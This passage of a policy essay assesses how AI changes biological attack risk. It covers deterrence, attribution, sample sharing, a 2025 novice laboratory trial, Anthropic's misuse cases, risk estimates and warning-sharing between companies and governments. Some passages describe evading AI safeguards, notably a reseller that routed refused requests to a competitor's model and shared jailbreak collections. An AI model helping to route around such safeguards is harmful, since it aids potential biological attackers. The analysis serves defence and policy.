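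Another contributor to War on the Rocks doubts that defences against natural outbreaks still suit deliberate attacks, since an attacker can now design a threat around them. Lawfare published a related criticism that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan concentrates on access controls and synthesis screening, even though screening relies on comparison with known dangers. Both criticisms apply most to fixed lists of diseases and stockpiles of particular drugs, and less to broad sequencing, adaptable vaccines and masks.

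National defences also face political obstacles. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that in 2025 the US health department withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health, including $8.9 billion tied to grants for monitoring and controlling infectious disease. A federal court ordered the department to reinstate the funds while a lawsuit continues, but only for the 23 states and the District of Columbia that sued. The White House has also lost its dedicated biosecurity staff. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) urged President Trump to restore that capacity.

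Britain has had a national Biological Security Strategy since 2023. The Council on Strategic Risks, an American research institute, called it an important step but said its implementation needed sustained attention, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. A national programme needs fewer governments to agree than a treaty does, but it still needs money and attention for many years after the last emergency.

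### How resilience is meant to deter

Deterrence traditionally takes two forms. Deterrence by punishment threatens an attacker with retaliation, and deterrence by denial stops an attacker from getting a weapon or achieving anything with it. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues consider both insufficient against biological attacks, because the victim may not know who attacked, and the attacker may have no state to retaliate against or may accept great risks. They propose deterrence by resilience, in which a country discourages attacks by showing it can limit the damage and recover quickly. This differs little from denial, and the Council on Strategic Risks uses the term "deterrence by denial" for Britain's strategy, which also aims at national resilience.

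A simple inequality shows how this is supposed to work. Let p be the attacker's estimate of the chance of success and G the value that the attacker places on success. Let q be the estimated chance of capture, C the cost of punishment and K the cost of preparing the attack. An attacker who weighs gains against losses goes ahead only if:

pG > qC + K

Resilience lowers p, and better attribution raises q. Suppose G and C are both 100, K is 5 and q is 0.2, so the right-hand side is 25. With a 50% chance of success, the left-hand side is 50 and the attack goes ahead. If resilience cuts the chance of success to 20%, the left-hand side falls to 20 and the attacker gives up.

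The result changes for an attacker who expects to die and does not fear punishment. C is then zero, the right-hand side falls to 5, and the attack goes ahead even with a 20% chance of success. Some attackers may value the attempt itself, or the fear it causes, so a quick recovery would only slightly reduce what they gain. Because p and q are the attacker's beliefs, waste water monitoring cannot deter a group that has never heard of it. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recognise this problem for attribution and want the United States to make its attribution abilities known.

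Failure alone may not discourage a determined group. Aum Shinrikyo went on to use sarin after its anthrax attack failed, and the prospect of a police raid may even have hastened the subway attack. But the cult must have cared about being caught, or it would not have kept inspectors out of its building in Kameido.

Even successful deterrence may only divert an attacker to a less prepared country, and a contagious disease could then arrive from there. Unlike a threat of retaliation, though, resilience reduces the number of deaths if an attack goes ahead.

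### Finding out who was responsible

Attribution means establishing whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, and who caused it. It has usually been slow. Investigators needed well over a decade to establish that the 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk came from an accident at a weapons plant. The FBI needed seven years in the anthrax letters case.

Investigators need early samples of the organism, a clear record of how it emerged and spread, and reference material for comparison. The comparison can reveal engineering because laboratories assemble DNA in characteristic ways. In a 2020 competition that Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe, a machine-learning system identified the correct laboratory for 81.9% of a set of engineered plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that researchers use as tools.

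That figure probably overstates what investigators could do after an attack. Such a system can recognise only laboratories whose work is in its training data, and public datasets contain little work from the laboratories that handle the most dangerous organisms. The Harvard group estimates that the datasets would have to grow ten to a hundred times to cover those laboratories. It is also unclear how well the method would work on a sequence designed entirely by an AI model. Even a correct match would identify only the laboratory, not the person responsible. Genetic evidence can also remain in dispute after years of work, as in the anthrax letters case.

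The Bipartisan Commission wants the government to pay for reference databases and for software that distinguishes natural sequences from AI-generated ones. It also proposes that design tools put identifying marks, called watermarks, in their output so that investigators could trace it. Watermarks would be of limited use with open-weight models, which users can alter.

American intelligence researchers have shown that they can match some engineered organisms to the laboratories that made them, but no agency has turned this work into a permanent service. A 2022 US strategy set the goal of assessing a biological threat within one week of obtaining a suitable sample. If an outbreak begins abroad, obtaining the sample may be the difficult part.

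### Samples and data from other countries

The government of the country where an outbreak begins usually controls the first samples and patient records. Vaccine developers need the organism's genetic sequence to begin, and investigators need early samples to establish its origin. Much of the resilience programme depends on this kind of foreign help, although masks, hospital beds and factories do not. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, who write mainly about American defences, say that the United States cannot build an attribution system alone.

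They want the United States to support monitoring in high-risk regions that does not rely on the host government's willingness to report, citing China's delayed reporting of COVID-19. Even this approach needs local partners. A country can test arriving travellers without another government's permission, but a disease found this way is already moving between countries.

The International Health Regulations are the main binding rules on reporting. A government must notify WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event on its territory may be an international emergency, whether the cause is natural, accidental or deliberate. The regulations set no penalty for failing to report and do not expressly require governments to share samples. Amendments that took effect in September 2025 added a higher level of alert, called a pandemic emergency. The United States had rejected the amendments two months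 earlier.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement should make sample sharing more dependable, but it is not yet in force. The World Health Assembly adopted it in May 2025 and left the rules on samples to an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS). Governments will not sign or ratify the agreement until they have finished the annex.

The dispute is about what a country receives for sharing a dangerous pathogen. Developing countries want a guaranteed share of the resulting vaccines and treatments. Richer countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences, according to the Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Without a record of who used a sequence, nobody can ask that user for a share of the vaccine. Anonymous access is also hard to reconcile with the Harvard group's proposal to tighten controls on high-risk biological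 data.

In September 2026 negotiators still had not agreed on how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential, or on the roles of laboratories and sequence databases. Writing for the advocacy group Third World Network, Ramakrishnan (2026) nevertheless found in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that positions were converging and delegates were in no hurry. Negotiators now aim to finish in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), and informal talks continued in Geneva in early December.

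The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after giving notice. Its health department accused WHO of declaring the COVID-19 emergency too late and of praising China despite evidence that it had suppressed information, as WIBC's *Trump Administration Finalizes U.S. Withdrawal From WHO* reported. WHO replied that it had alerted the world by 11 January 2020 and denied having a political agenda, according to The Citizen's *WHO regrets US withdrawal, warns of global health risks* (2026).

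The complaint about late information has some merit, since WHO depends on what its members report. But withdrawal has not given American agencies a better source. The Independent's *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization* reported that officials admitted they had not resolved the loss of foreign data that could give early warning of a pandemic. Withdrawal also appears to end American participation in the exchange of influenza data that guides vaccine decisions. The partisan World Socialist Web Site's *United States blocks UN pandemic preparedness declaration* (2026) reported that the United States also opposed a wider UN text on preparedness.

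The Trump administration's alternative is to deal with countries one at a time. The State Department signed health agreements with dozens of them in December 2025. In August 2026 Sherwood-Randall and colleagues objected that the agreements were not public and did not seem to encourage neighbouring countries to share information with each other. Some texts have since become available. Patnaik (2026), in *A Closer Look*, introduced a compilation of provisions on specimens and biological data from the agreements with Nigeria and Zambia.

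Bilateral agreements of this kind can give the United States samples without a global treaty, as supporters of small coalitions would hope. They are less useful for tracking an outbreak that spreads to a country that has not signed one. They also depend on choosing the right partners in advance. China, where doctors found the first known cases of COVID-19, is unlikely to sign, and if another pandemic began there, American laboratories would have to wait for whatever the Chinese government released.

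## How much AI adds to the risk of a biological attack

If AI barely changes the chance of a biological attack, governments have much less reason to test AI models, restrict who may use them and negotiate with rivals about both. Preparing for outbreaks makes sense either way. Attacks are too rare for anyone to measure their likelihood directly, so researchers have tested AI models on relevant questions, watched novices use them in a laboratory, studied suspicious user accounts and asked experts for estimates. Much of the apparent conflict in the results arises because the studies cover different users and different generations of model.

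AI models first did well on question-and-answer tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems. OpenAI warned that year, in a statement quoted by GovAI, that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. But these tests don't measure whether a novice could work out what to ask and then do the work, because experts write the questions and answering them takes no manual skill.

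### The 2025 laboratory trial

The largest published test of whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates. About half studied a biological science, but none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

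The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use as a tool. Participants had a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included things they didn't need. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

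Three of the tasks formed a core sequence, and the researchers had announced in advance that their main measure would be the share of people who completed all three. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

That is a difference of one person, so it is weak evidence about whether AI helps. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, accordingly claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect" in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

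The participants with AI did somewhat better on parts of the work. Of these, 68.8% succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and that gap was statistically significant. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 smaller steps across four of the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

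Because the results were sparse, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. A figure below 1 would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, so the range runs from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling. They put the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5%. They devised this analysis after the main comparison had proved uninformative, so it carries less weight than a planned one.

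The success rates are a poor measure of what a terrorist could do. The trial supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. In other ways the trial was harder than real life. Participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had eight weeks, while a determined group might take years. Only the comparison between the two groups is informative, and it applies to novices using the models of mid-2025. They had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

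### Bad advice or unpractised hands

The dispute over Aum Shinrikyo's failed anthrax attack was about whether expert advice could have supplied what the cult lacked. Biologists often call what was missing tacit knowledge, which is skill gained through practice that is hard to write down. If novices fail mainly because they lack tacit knowledge, chatbots will be of limited use to them however much the models improve, but better models will help them more if they fail because the advice they get is wrong.

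The trial contains evidence for both explanations. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, so they probably needed to watch someone do the work. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while the other group increasingly believed it would have helped.

The researchers had expected growing cells to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the group without AI managed it. Both groups had much more trouble assembling DNA, partly because they had to know which materials to request. The models often recommended the wrong ones. Participants with AI made their first requests sooner, but those requests were correct about as often as the other group's.

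In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and from RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis of the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also reported that such advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. For example, a 2025 model recommended the wrong materials and method, while a 2026 model recommended the right ones.

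This makes the trial less reassuring than its headline result suggests, because a fault in the models partly held the novices back, and newer models appear to have less of it. A novice might still fail today, since the user has to ask a useful question, recognise a good answer and carry it out. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and the people who used AI most were no better at growing cells than those who used it least. A more accurate model might make up for an unskilled user, but only another trial can establish whether it does.

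### Five cases from Anthropic's records

The best public evidence about trained users comes from Anthropic's own investigations. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of the cases are biological. Anthropic describes the people in these five cases as working scientists and does not claim that any of them meant harm.

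| Work | Apparent user | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application for research that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous | Virologists, with the work planned at a military institute | Blocked the requests; Claude later helped to edit related research |
| Planning of research on how bird flu adapts to mammals | A researcher at a credible institution | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
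| Grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox | A state-associated disease laboratory | Did not block it; Claude drafted the application in about an hour |
| Catalogue of animal venoms and software for designing variants, with a medical aim | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Mostly let it proceed |
| Computer redesign of toxins, presented largely as medical work | A researcher in a national programme | Mostly let it proceed |

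In three of the five cases, most of the work went ahead, so the headline of Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* is too simple. Anthropic says it designed its filters to allow this. They are meant to stop novices from making known weapons, and a filter strict enough to stop an expert's research on toxins would also stop research on painkillers.

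Even where the filters worked, the researchers had other options. Through the first case, Anthropic found a service that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed the authorities and other AI companies, but the operator was back within days. When Claude would refuse a request, the service sent it to a competitor's model instead. One company's safeguards can thus push users towards a less careful company, which is consistent with the weakest-link argument.

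In the bird flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic estimates that Claude's help was limited and mostly clerical, with some assistance in analysing data and designing studies. Anthropic thinks its more capable models would have helped more. This is a company's estimate of how useful its own product was, and there is no comparison group to check it against.

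Anthropic judged the cases largely by their context, including links to military or state institutions, attempts to hide the user's location and, in the toxin case, an instruction to keep the names of the toxins vague in progress reports. It argues that only an unsophisticated user would mention a weapon, because an expert can present the same work as ordinary research. There is a precedent in the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

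But this way of reasoning makes suspicion hard to disprove, because it gives little weight to innocent-looking conversations. Concealment is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a scientist in a country where Anthropic does not offer its models has to hide their location even to get help with cancer research. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity connected with institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

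Outsiders cannot check any of Anthropic's findings because the company withheld the names of the institutions and countries, out of a reasonable concern that identifying the scientists could endanger them. Anthropic also has an interest in its conclusion that companies should give only verified users access to the most powerful biological capabilities. The governments that received the findings are better placed to assess them.

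The five cases involve state-linked laboratories, which already have trained staff and equipment and mainly use AI to work faster. The cases are only indirect evidence about terrorism, in that they indicate that skilled biologists find the models useful enough to go to some trouble to use them, and the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters case was a skilled biologist. Anthropic does not present the cases as evidence that Claude is contributing to an imminent biological threat.

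### What developers can no longer rule out

Anthropic's tests clearly showed that its 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4, were far from being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The company no longer gives that assurance for its current models. In 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 with what it describes as precautionary restrictions on a wide range of biological questions.

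Such an announcement means that Anthropic's tests can no longer rule out that its newest models enable someone to make a weapon, not that Anthropic has found that they do. This is partly because the models have improved and partly because the tests measure ability in a controlled setting, so they cannot establish what a person would achieve with a model. A government will overreact if it treats the announcement as proof of danger, but if it waits for proof, it may be waiting for something that no test can provide.

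GovAI's paper tries to define a threshold that people outside the company could also use. It names three abilities that would each weaken a barrier to an attack by an individual or a very small group: identifying a virus that could cause an epidemic, coaching someone through the laboratory work, and planning the operation. The threshold for laboratory coaching is the most exact. A model would cross it if a randomised trial found that AI enabled an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza.

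The 2025 trial comes closest to that test, although its tasks were easier. Luca Righetti wrote the GovAI paper and was also a senior author of the trial, so the two are not independent. The AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than that of the group without AI, whereas GovAI's threshold was a ten-point rise. But the 95% confidence interval for the main result, the ratio of the two success rates, extends up to 2.62. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, a ratio of 2.62 would mean a rate of about 17% with AI, a rise of slightly more than ten points. The mid-2025 models probably did not cross GovAI's threshold, but the trial was too small to rule it out.

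### Specialised design tools

The AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria are the most advanced published example of what biological design tools can produce, and even the ones that worked closely resembled known viruses. A human pathogen would be much harder to design, partly because it is harder to test. Scientists can find out quickly and safely whether a new virus kills bacteria, and can discard the many designs that fail. A virus that infects people has to withstand the immune system and pass from one person to another, and no simple laboratory test can confirm that it would spread through a population, so a designer would have far less feedback. There is also much less data for models to learn from on what makes a virus spread among people than on what makes a genetic sequence look natural.

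These obstacles hinder a small group more than a state, which can spend years on experiments. They may weaken if general-purpose models learn to use the specialised ones. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND assessment, examined whether AI agents can do this and recommended targeted testing of the agents' ability to design.

GovAI estimates 14,000 expected deaths a year from the kind of attack it studies if AI could coach someone through both the laboratory work and the operation. If AI could also identify suitable viruses, the estimate rises to 50,000, with a range from 3,000 to almost a million. That ability would include spreading existing sensitive information, so the increase does not depend entirely on AI inventing something new.

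### From ability to yearly risk

More capable people do not automatically mean more attacks, because few people want to cause an epidemic. GovAI accounts for this by multiplying several estimates together. In simplified form, the yearly probability of an epidemic from such an attack is:

P = N × R × E

N is the number of people who could make a suitable virus without being caught or stopped, R is the share of them who would try in a given year, and E is the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic. GovAI estimates that N is about 89,000 today and E is 20%. Its central estimate for P, the chance that such an attempt starts an epidemic in a given year, is 0.15%, which implies that about one capable person in 12 million tries each year.

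In the scenario with AI coaching, N rises elevenfold to 981,000, but P rises only sevenfold, to about 1%. Most of the newly capable people are science graduates without a laboratory doctorate, and GovAI assumes they are much less likely to try than the trained biologists who were already capable. The estimate therefore depends heavily on R, for which there are only a handful of historical cases. If R were ten times smaller, the whole risk would be too.

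GovAI asked six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, to review its figures. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before and after they learned the result of the laboratory trial. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the survey's results. The table compares the central estimates.

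| Source | Event | Estimate without greater AI help | Estimate with greater AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI's author | Epidemic caused by an individual or very small group, per year | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| GovAI's reviewers | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Parry and colleagues | Outbreak in 2028 that people cause deliberately or by accident, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% before the trial result, 0.2% after it | 0.7% if a new trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without |

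The estimates vary more than the central figures suggest. In the larger survey, a quarter of respondents put the chance of a major outbreak at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a two-hundredfold difference. The upper end of GovAI's range for today's risk, 1.4%, is higher than its central estimate for the scenario with AI coaching. The larger survey's percentages also cover laboratory accidents, so they are not estimates of terrorism alone.

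Learning the trial's result had only a modest effect on respondents' estimates of the risk of an outbreak. Before the trial ended, the median respondent expected 12% of novices to succeed without AI and 27% with it. Afterwards, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, of whom 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. Their views moved noticeably closer together, but by then they had also seen one another's forecasts.

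Some specialists dismiss AI-enabled attacks as speculative, and the trial gave them some support. Of the three groups that forecast its results, the virologists were the least accurate, with median predictions of 30% success without AI and 40% with it. But those figures imply that AI would improve a novice's chances by only about a third, which is close to what the Bayesian model later estimated. The superforecasters came closer to the actual success rates but expected AI to double a novice's chances. The virologists seem to have overestimated the novices but been roughly right about how little the AI of the time would help them.

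Even a small probability of an attack can justify a large effort to prevent one. GovAI calculates that the AI coaching scenario would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which it values at about $100 billion. These figures are averages over many years, most of which would have no attack. Safeguards that cost a fraction of that sum would be worthwhile even if they prevented only part of the added risk. This argument fails if AI never provides the help that the scenario assumes, but experiments can partly test whether it will.

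### A more informative trial

Another trial with the same design would benefit from current models but would have the same statistical weakness if few people succeeded. The number of participants needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual level of significance, is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] ÷ (p2 − p1)²

To detect AI doubling the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as in the 2025 trial. If participants were experienced enough for 30% of them to succeed without AI, a trial could detect a doubling to 60% with about 40 people in each group.

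Participants with some training would also be closer to the people who matter most to the risk. A biology graduate with a year in a laboratory can tell when a model is wrong and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues suggest this may be why trained researchers have reported larger benefits from AI than the novices in their study did. GovAI's scenario assumes that AI coaching would raise the share of biologists with laboratory doctorates who could make a virus from 20% to 40%. A trial with skilled participants and a harmless virus could test whether coaching has a similar effect. It could also include AI agents that operate specialised tools.

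Tests also need to produce results quickly. The results of the 2025 trial were published almost eight months after its first session, and by then developers had released newer models. A testing body such as UK AISI or CAISI could repeat the same tasks every year to show governments the trend. The forecasters in the larger survey expect little change. Their median prediction is that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues point out, however, that AI models have often exceeded forecasts of their scores on other tests.

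If a new trial found that 50% of novices could complete the core tasks, the median forecaster would raise the estimated risk of a major outbreak in 2028 to 1.3%. This increase is large but smaller than the increase in skill, because the forecasters also consider whether anyone would try and whether an attempt would succeed outside the laboratory. Laboratory trials can't measure how many people want to start an epidemic, so governments depend on intelligence, police work, and what AI companies notice about their users.

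## Whether companies, agencies and allies can share warnings

An AI company's information about a user can prevent an attack only if it reaches someone with the power to investigate. Companies and governments can tell each other which people look dangerous and what the models can do. They now test models together regularly, although the arrangements are voluntary and the White House has already interrupted one of them. Warnings about people depend on each company's judgement and on laws written mostly for other purposes.

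### The path of one warning

Suppose an American company's filters flag the account of a user in Britain. Over several weeks the user has asked about growing viruses, repeatedly tried to get around the model's refusals, and asked about renting laboratory space. The user might be planning an attack, but might also be a novelist or a student of biosecurity.

The company's misuse team looks at the account first. It can read the conversations because the user accepted the terms of service, but no general American law requires it to look for terrorists. If the user runs an open-weight model at home, no company sees the conversations, so none can give a warning. The company may also not know who or where the user is if they bought access through a reseller like the one Anthropic discovered.

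The team must then decide whether to tell the authorities. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that carry or store people's communications from volunteering the contents to the government. It makes an exception when a company believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. The exception clearly covers a bomb threat, but it may not cover a few weeks of suspicious questions, since any attack could be a year away. It is also unclear how far the Act covers conversations with a chatbot.

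Newer laws on AI incidents are of little help. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, usually within 15 days. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office. Both laws mainly concern harm that has already happened or a failure of the model, so they probably don't require a developer to report a user who has asked alarming questions but hurt nobody.

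The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, thinks these laws and voluntary warnings should remain separate. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines information sharing as a continuing, voluntary exchange and incident reporting as a formal notice to an authority after a defined event. The Forum warns that companies share less when they fear a penalty, a lawsuit or the loss of a competitive advantage, and that they will limit what they say if joining a voluntary exchange could trigger a legal duty to report. The Forum's members would have to comply with any such duty, so they have an interest in keeping it narrow.

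The Forum also observes that information can fail to reach those who need it because nobody has the job of receiving it. That problem would affect this warning. CAISI is the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and research, but it does not investigate people. The FBI does, and it takes tips from anyone, but the official who reads the tip may be unable to judge whether the questions were sinister or routine biology.

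Banks have a clearer system. American law requires them to report suspicious transactions to one office in the Treasury and protects them from being sued for doing so. This produced about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 financial year. A similar duty for AI companies would settle who receives a warning, but it would also encourage them to report every doubtful case.

If the company does contact the FBI, agents can make limited inquiries, called assessments, without evidence of a crime. They can compare the user's name with their own files and ask the intelligence agencies what they know. They usually need a warrant to obtain conversations that the company did not volunteer. If the FBI finds that the user is in touch with a violent group, it may be unable to tell the company, because that would expose an informant or an intercepted message. The company then never learns whether its suspicion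 was right and cannot use the case to improve its filters.

The company also has to decide whether to close the account in the meantime. Closing it ends the model's help but alerts the user, who can move to another model that nobody monitors. Leaving it open preserves the evidence, but few companies would want to explain later why they kept serving a suspected terrorist.

Because the user lives in Britain, the FBI would probably tell MI5. This is the best-established step, since the two countries' intelligence services have exchanged secrets since the Second World War. A service normally may not pass on a secret without the sender's consent, so MI5 might need American permission before briefing a local police force or the health agency UKHSA. British investigators could then obtain the records themselves, because an agreement in force since 2022 lets them order data directly from American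 companies in serious criminal cases.

The company could also call MI5 directly. Since 2008, British law has allowed anyone to give information to the intelligence services without breaching a duty of confidence. But the emergency exception in the American Act covers only American authorities. Where the Act applies, the company could give MI5 the account details but probably not the conversations.

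The last step is much less certain if the user lives in a country with weaker ties to the United States. A 2015 directive requires American intelligence agencies to warn the intended victims of an impending killing, including foreigners, but only when the information is credible and specific, and a few weeks of odd questions are neither. The FBI could still send a message through its attaché at an embassy or through INTERPOL. It would have to consider whether the other government would investigate fairly or use the tip as an excuse to arrest a scientist it already disliked.

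### Pooling weak signals

The user in this example might have divided the work among several companies, so that none of them saw enough to worry about. RAND addressed this problem in an August 2026 report proposing a "defence-in-depth" strategy, which uses several layers of protection so that none has to be perfect. In a RAND podcast, lead author Steph Guerra said that it focuses on the worst cases, at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the strategy's nine measures would limit access to dangerous information, make materials harder to obtain, detect misuse and deter attackers.

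RAND expects limits on access to stop individuals with few resources, but not states or other well-equipped groups, so it also wants governments and companies to watch for misuse. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises the reasoning. An attacker may try several AI models, approach several makers of synthetic DNA and buy equipment from separate vendors. Each company sees something ambiguous, but their combined observations form a recognisable pattern. RAND concludes that combining them requires a central system for sharing information, which no single organisation can provide.

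Probability theory explains why this could work. Suppose that one person in 100,000 who uses AI for biology is planning an attack. Suppose also that there are four warning signals, each five times as common among attackers as among everyone else, and that the signals are independent of one another. The odds that a person who shows all four is an attacker are:

odds = (1 ÷ 100,000) × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 ÷ 100,000 = 1 ÷ 160

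If a company sees only one of the four signals, the chance that the person it flags is an attacker is 1 in 20,000, and the company will reasonably ignore it. Pooling all four signals raises the chance to about 1 in 160, but that still means flagging about 160 innocent people for every attacker.

Estimating how many attackers the system would miss requires knowing how common each signal is, as well as the odds. This example assumes that each signal appears in half of all attackers and a tenth of other people, which keeps the ratio at five to one. It also assumes 100 attackers among ten million users, a deliberately high number that keeps the arithmetic simple. The table shows the results of flagging people with at least a given number of the four signals.

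| Signals required | Attackers flagged, out of 100 | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 94 | 3,440,000 | 36,700 |
| At least two | 69 | 523,000 | 7,600 |
| At least three | 31 | 37,000 | 1,200 |
| All four | 6 | 1,000 | 160 |

A system that flags people only when all four signals are present misses 94 of the 100 attackers. One that flags people when any two are present finds most of the attackers, but it also flags more than half a million innocent people, far more than any police force could investigate.

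Real signals would also be less informative than these because they are not independent. A virologist asks an AI model about viruses, orders synthetic DNA and buys laboratory equipment, all for the same legitimate reason. Once we know from the first signal that someone is a working biologist, the others add little. If the first signal multiplied the odds by 5 and each of the other three by only 1.5, the final odds would be about 1 in 5,900.

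Government intelligence could raise the odds of guilt much more than another commercial signal would. Suppose the police know that someone belongs to a violent group, and that membership is 1,000 times as common among attackers as among others. On its own, this raises the odds from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. Combined with the four commercial signals, it raises them to about six to one in favour of guilt. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why pooling warnings among companies can't replace having an agency compare those warnings with its own files.

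Most people such a system wrongly flagged would be biologists, because its signals describe what biologists do. Some might lose access to a model in the middle of a project, wait longer for an order or have trouble getting a visa, without ever learning why. Others might avoid useful research for fear of attracting attention. An agency's response to a flag should therefore depend on how likely the flag is to be correct. A 1 in 160 chance can justify discreetly checking records the agency already holds, but not a raid or a ban.

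The pooled records would be sensitive even if nobody misused them. A system that connects a person's questions to their purchases has to identify that person across several companies, and nearly everyone in it would be innocent. Thieves and foreign intelligence services would want a copy. Experts at a workshop by RAND and NTI considered "privacy-preserving information sharing" between AI and biosecurity specialists essential for early warning, according to RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures*. Companies could, for example, turn customers' identifying details into codes and compare only the codes, learning about a customer only when there was a match. But a careful attacker would use a different name and payment card with each supplier, so the codes would never match.

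### What companies have shared so far

AI companies already have one scheme for sharing information. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement, and a pilot began among Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum had to design the scheme so that companies could talk frankly without revealing trade secrets or breaking competition laws, which restrict cooperation between rivals.

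The agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats to models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, including biological ones. The Forum defines a threat as an attempt to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards would fit that definition, but asking five companies a few harmless-looking questions each, as RAND fears someone might, would not clearly fit. The agreement's categories are therefore better suited to protecting models than to detecting a plot.

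The Frontier Model Forum says its members have shared methods for making models safer and collections of "jailbreaks", which are instructions that defeat a model's safeguards. According to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling questions about biology that could serve good or bad purposes. This sharing is useful because a trick that works on one company's model often works on another's. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), from a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, called the details of the agreement's implementation and use unclear. The Forum's later accounts describe the types of information shared, but it has not published how many items its members shared, how quickly, or whether any of them concerned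 a suspected attacker.

Two of the five companies whose tools the Boko Haram militants used, SpaceXAI and DeepSeek, are not among the six in the pilot, though the Forum plans to invite other leading AI companies. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments, so it had no agreed way to tell the FBI or MI5 about a warning that one member had given another.

Individual companies can go further, as Anthropic did when it reported the reseller. Deciding case by case lets a company act quickly, but a government cannot base its plans on warnings it may not receive.

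### Testing models together

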